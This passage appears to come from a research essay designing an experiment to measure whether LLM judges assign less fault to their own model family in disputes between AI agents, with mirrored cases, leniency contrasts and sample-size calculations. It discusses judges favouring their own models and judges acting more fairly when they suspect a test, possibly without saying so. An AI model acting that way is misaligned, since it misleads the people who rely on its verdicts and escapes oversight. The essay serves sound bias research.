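Each case is the file from a transaction between two agents that ended in a loss. The experimenters start with a transaction that went well and insert one main error, so they know what caused the loss. The agent that makes this error is the responsible system. They also give the other agent a smaller lapse, so that a reasonable judge would divide the fault. In the food case, the main error might be booking unrefrigerated transport, and the smaller lapse might be leaving the temperature field blank.

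Every case has two versions. In one, the shipping agent runs on GPT and the ordering agent on Claude. In the other, the models swap roles, but the conduct, the loss and the order of events stay the same. Across the two versions, each model therefore makes the same error at the same step, so a habit of blaming early or late steps can't be mistaken for leniency. The main error is in the first agent's step in half of the cases and in the second agent's step in the other half.

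A test of leniency needs a pilot, because many invented errors will be useless. If every judge puts all the fault on one agent, for example, the case leaves no room for blame to shift. Arslan ran a similar pilot for the software chain in *Audit Without Verification*. He tried six kinds of defect on 50 cases each and kept the two that agents reported between 5% and 90% of the time. He had designed some defects to involve the same relative shortfall as in the supply chain, but GPT agents never reported them. After he rebuilt one around file counts that have to match exactly, they reported it 42% of the time.

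The judge must also be able to answer that neither agent was at fault. When Arslan's prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, the auditor accepted the claim in 62.3% of faultless GPT-chain cases and 83.3% of faultless Claude-chain cases, even though no agent had raised an alarm. Some files should therefore describe a loss that neither agent could have prevented, such as a sudden breakdown of the truck's cooling unit.

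The judges need screening too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* required a judge to pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Such a rule is useful for judges like Llama-3.2-3B, whose measured self-preference was almost exactly zero only because the model hardly ever picked the same answer after the order changed. Awuni and colleagues dropped Falcon 40B under a rule they had set in advance, because it declared a tie in 88.5% of comparisons, against an average of 3.4% for the other judges. A judge that divides the blame equally in nearly every dispute should be excluded for the same reason.

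### What changes between versions

For the GPT judge, the responsible system is either the judge model itself, a sibling, or a model from one of two outside families, Claude and Gemini. These cases come from four pairs of agents: GPT against Claude, a GPT sibling against a Claude sibling, GPT against Gemini, and Claude against Gemini. The Claude judge reads the same files, but for it Claude is the judge's own family and GPT is an outside family.

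The experimenters vary three cues separately. One is the name label, which is true, false or absent. False labels swap the two agents' names, and files without names call them "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". The experimenters use equal numbers of true and false labels so that the name in a file doesn't predict which model wrote the messages. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used the same arrangement for story elements.

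The wording of the log is either original or paraphrased. Software determines every action and form entry, and the models write only the messages and explanations around them. For the paraphrased version, another model rewrites both agents' messages. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite its research proposals, but one of the judges was Claude Opus 4.7, and text rewritten by a model from its own family may have been familiar to it. The rewriting model should come from a family with no judge or agent in the experiment. Experimenters can check the paraphrases by measuring how predictable the two agents' messages are to each judge, as Awuni and colleagues did with answers. If messages from the judge's own family are still more predictable after paraphrasing, traces of that family's style remain.

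The third cue is implicit authorship. In most sessions the user supplies the whole log as a file, but in some the responsible agent's messages appear as the judge's own earlier turns. These sessions omit names, because another model's name on a booking in the judge's own turn would contradict the implied authorship. The experimenters present every responsible system's messages this way, so they can tell whether a judge protects only actions that its own model actually took.

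Each judge's instructions state which model it is, so that it can recognise its own name.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the cues. In one part of his experiment, Arslan compared telling agents that they were individually responsible for raising alarms with telling them that they shared the responsibility. Individual responsibility improved GPT-4.1 Mini's ability to separate faulty cases from faultless ones by 9.3 points under one wording, but by only 0.8 and 1.4 points under two others, neither distinguishable from zero. The experimenters should therefore write several versions of the question about fault and rotate them evenly across the cases.

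### The leniency contrast

Let b(j, r) be the mean fault share that a judge from family j gives to a responsible system from family r. For two families A and B,

leniency = ½[b(A,A) + b(B,B)] − ½[b(A,B) + b(B,A)]

The first bracket contains the judges' verdicts on their own models, and the second contains their verdicts on each other's. A negative result means the judges assign less fault to their own models. Gabriel Wu suggested a very similar contrast for ratings of how suspicious an action looks, in the LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*.

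Suppose A is GPT, B is Claude, and the judges give these invented mean fault shares:

| Judge | GPT agent responsible | Claude agent responsible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 46% | 58% |
| Claude | 54% | 50% |

The judges' average for their own models is (46 + 50) / 2 = 48, and their average for each other's models is (58 + 54) / 2 = 56. Leniency is 48 − 56 = −8 points.

A judge's general severity doesn't affect this result. If the Claude judge were six points harsher on everybody, its shares would be 60% and 56%. Both averages would rise by three points, to 51 and 59, and the difference would still be −8. A model's general reputation doesn't affect it either. "Reputation" covers anything that affects both judges equally, including real differences in how well the models explain their actions. If both judges added five points of fault whenever Claude was responsible, both averages would rise by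 2.5 points.

The cancellation depends on these influences being additive. They may not be additive near 0% or 100%, where a share has little room to move, so cases with a fair share closer to the middle are safer.

The eight points are also the gap between two versions of a case, which is larger than the error in any one verdict. In both versions of a dispute between GPT and Claude agents, the GPT judge sees an agent from its own family on one side. If a fair share is 52% and each judge always moves four points of fault away from its own family, the averages are 48% and 56%, but a company in a single dispute would gain or lose only four points.

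For same-family leniency, the judges stay the same and their siblings, A′ and B′, become the agents:

same-family leniency = ½[b(A,A′) + b(B,B′)] − ½[b(A,B′) + b(B,A′)]

These cases involve neither judge's own model, so own-model leniency can't contribute to the result. If this contrast is −5 and the first one is −8, the judges favour other models in their family but favour their own model somewhat more.

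### What a third family and a file without names add

With only two families, the contrast measures the two judges' average leniency but not how lenient each one is. In the example, the GPT judge assigns 12 points less fault to its own model than to Claude, while the Claude judge assigns four points less to its own model than to GPT. The GPT judge may be three times as lenient as the Claude judge, or both may be lenient by eight points, with Claude's worse reputation adding four points to the GPT judge's gap and subtracting four from the Claude judge's.

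The Gemini judge can help to decide. If it assigns 50% of the fault to GPT and 54% to Claude for the same errors, Claude's reputation adds about four points to its share of the fault, and both judges are lenient by eight points. If it assigns 52% to each, the GPT judge is lenient by 12 points and the Claude judge by four. This assumes that the Gemini judge has no bias of its own for or against either family. A judge from a fourth family would help to check that assumption.

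The experiment should report each judge separately because their biases may run in opposite directions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* paired answers of nearly equal quality and measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders. It compared this with how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those judges were choosing between answers, not assigning fault, but a test of fault should still look for harshness as well as leniency.

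The third family also helps to separate bias towards one agent from bias against the other. In disputes between Claude and Gemini agents, neither agent comes from the GPT judge's own family. If the judge still assigns Claude more fault than Gemini for the same error, and the other judges' verdicts don't suggest that Claude has a bad reputation generally, the GPT judge is probably biased against Claude in particular. A bias against all other families wouldn't show up in this comparison, because it would apply to both agents. To look for that, the experimenters could ask the judge in a separate session to rate one agent's conduct alone, without dividing fault between two agents.

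Removing names from the files shows how much of the leniency depends on labels. Suppose the contrast is −8 with true names, −3 without names, and zero without names after paraphrasing. The names then account for about five points and the wording for three. False names can test this. If the two effects are additive, judges should favour the model labelled as their own by five points and their own model's wording by three, so the contrast based on true authorship should be +2.

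### Measuring the award twice

The share of fault a model assigns doesn't reliably predict how the model will act on it. In the game Okada and colleagues studied, the responsibility agents claimed had little connection with how far they compromised with their partners. The experiment therefore measures the award directly, in two ways.

In the free version, the judge sets the fault shares and then an award. In the fixed version, the judge receives the shares as settled facts in a new session, such as 60% for the carrier and 40% for the retailer, and sets only the award. The contrast for awards is calculated in the same way as the one for fault, using mean dollars instead of mean fault shares. The judge can't be lenient about fault in the fixed version, so a negative contrast there must come from how it sets the award.

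Some of the loss, such as lost customers, should not be documented by an invoice, because otherwise the fixed version would test only multiplication. The sum claimed has to be the same in both mirrored versions. The rule should also have no threshold, since a threshold could let a few cases dominate the average.

Suppose the contrast is −$900 in the free version and −$300 in the fixed version. Roughly $600 of the $900 then comes from the fault shares and $300 from the remedy. This split is only approximate because a judge might treat shares it set itself differently from shares it was given.

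### How many cases the experiment needs

For one judge, the paired difference in each case is the fault share when the judge's own model was responsible minus the fault share when the other model was responsible. The standard deviation of these differences across cases might be 20 points, but this is a guess that should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study.

Suppose the experimenters want to detect an average shift of four points. A two-sided test at the 5% level would report a shift 5% of the time when there was none, and 80% power means that it would detect a real four-point shift 80% of the time. The number of case pairs is approximately

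n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift² = 7.84 × 400 / 16 = 196

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the shift to two points quadruples the number to 784. If the standard deviation is 30 instead of 20, a four-point shift needs 441 pairs.

Asking the same judge about the same case several times has limited benefit, because it averages out the randomness in the judge's answers but not the differences between cases. Suppose 300 of the 400 units of variance come from the cases and 100 from random variation between runs. Three runs reduce the total to 300 + 100/3, or about 333, and the experiment then needs about 163 pairs. Even with unlimited runs, it would still need 147. An experimenter who ran 66 cases three times each and counted the results as 198 independent answers would have only about 43% power. The analysis therefore has to treat all the answers about one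 case as a cluster.

Adding judges can reduce the number of cases further. If two judges' paired differences each have a standard deviation of 20 and are uncorrelated, averaging them halves the variance, and 98 pairs are enough. If the correlation is 0.4, about 137 pairs are needed. These numbers apply to the average of the two judges. Testing four judges separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for four tests, takes about 279 pairs.

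Running one judge more times is no substitute for using different judges. In and colleagues found that when models were asked which step had failed, repeated answers from one model disagreed far less than answers from different models. A large number of cases also cannot make a few judges representative of all models. If leniency varies between judges with a standard deviation of eight points, the average of four judges has a standard error of at least 8/√4 = 4 points, however many cases they judge.

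The design is large but feasible. Four pairs of agents in two mirrored versions make eight files per case. Each file appears in eight forms. Six present the log as a file (three labels in two wordings), and two put the action in the judge's own turn. For 196 cases that makes 12,544 sessions per judge, or 112,896 for three judges with three runs each. The fixed-award sessions double the total to about 226,000. Arslan sent more requests than that to each of his chain models, though long dispute files would make each session here more expensive.

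### From results to explanations

Inserted errors can't be used to detect leniency that arises because a judge and the model it judges tend to make the same errors. Each system is shown making the same inserted error in turn, so a judge that misses the error will be equally lenient in both versions, and the contrast will be zero. The experiment therefore needs a second set of cases in which each model carries out the task and the experimenters keep the errors it makes. Both judges read the same errors, so differences in seriousness cancel in the contrast and no separate quality baseline is needed. If GPT judges overlook GPT errors and Claude judges overlook Claude errors, the contrast will be negative.

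These are the patterns that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Name effect | The judges assign less fault to the family named in the file, even when the name is false. The contrast is near zero without names. |
| Style effect | The contrast is negative without names and moves towards zero after paraphrasing. |
| Shared error | The contrast is near zero for inserted errors but negative for the models' own errors, even without names and after paraphrasing. |
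| Role effect | The judges assign less fault to an action in their own turn, whichever model took it. The contrast is near zero when the action is in a file. |
| None | The contrast is near zero for every judge under every condition. |

To test for a name effect, r in the formula must be the family named in the file, with true and false labels combined. To test for a style effect, r must be the family that wrote the messages. The test for a role effect is simpler and compares the fault share for an action in the judge's own turn with the share for the same action in a file. It doesn't compare families because a judge that excuses everything in its own turn shows no difference between them.

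Several effects can occur together. The contrast for inserted errors might also stay negative without names and after paraphrasing, a result that fits none of the rows. Since the actions are identical, the judge would then have to be responding to the content of the explanations, perhaps because models from one family justify a booking with similar arguments. Removing the explanations and leaving only the form entries would test this.

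With 196 pairs and a standard deviation of 20, the estimate in the last row has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. A result of exactly zero would therefore rule out leniency of more than about three points, but not a one-point bias.

With this many conditions, experimenters could find some pattern by chance, so they should publish their plan for the main analysis before collecting the data. Awuni and colleagues set aside about a third of their prompts in advance to confirm what they found in the rest. They also recalculated their result in 72 ways, for example by changing how they treated ties and which judges they used. Judges favoured their own family in all 72, but the size of the effect ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. An experimenter who chose among such analyses after seeing the results could therefore report either a small or a large effect.

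### Objections to the design

A judge may notice that it is in a test and behave more fairly. Mirrored versions don't solve this, because suspicion could reduce the leniency being measured. To reduce suspicion, the experimenters can show each session only one version, leave any mention of bias out of the prompt, and mix in ordinary disputes between people. They can also search the judges' reasoning for remarks about a test and compare the sessions with and without them. If leniency is weaker in sessions with such remarks, the overall figure is probably too low. False names add to the risk, because a judge may notice that the style doesn't match the name. Paraphrased files largely avoid that mismatch, so a name effect that appears only in them would suggest that the judges noticed the false names in the other files. None of this detects a judge that suspects a test and doesn't mention it,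 so a finding of no leniency would be less secure than a finding of leniency.

Invented cases may also be too tidy, because real files contain irrelevant messages, missing records and faults unrelated to the agents. Richer material with known causes exists. *EAIR* (2026) had an auditor examine 100 records from simulated businesses, 44 of which contained a planted failure. The auditor reported a risk in all 44, and in 43 of them every finding cited at least one of the planted steps. Files like these might be too easy to reveal bias about causation, though judges could still differ over how to divide the fault. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have released the BLAME benchmark, which has up to 12 agents per session and includes faults that start with equipment or people. Their software can also replay a stored session under changed conditions, which is close to what mirrored versions require.

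A further check would swap only the model names in records of failures that nobody planted, such as those in Who&When. The experimenters could not control the wording or seriousness of the errors, but they could see whether the name effect still appears in less orderly files.

The last objection, that fault may have no single right answer, doesn't invalidate the contrast, because the contrast compares the same judge's verdicts on the same conduct. Experts do often disagree about fault. Of the steps that at least one of In and colleagues' three experts marked as failing, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. One expert might put 40% of the fault on the shipping agent and another 70%, but neither has a reason to change the figure when the agent runs on a different model. Disputed cases may even be the best place to look for leniency, since a judge can shift the fault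 there without saying anything implausible. The experimenters should report them separately from the clear ones.

Without a right answer, though, the contrast can't show which of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that assigns 48% of the fault to its own model and 56% to another might be lenient to the first, harsh to the second, or both. Fault shares from experts would help where the experts roughly agree, but they take a long time to collect. Annotators for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer logs, and at that pace three experts each judging 196 cases would need about 300 hours in total.
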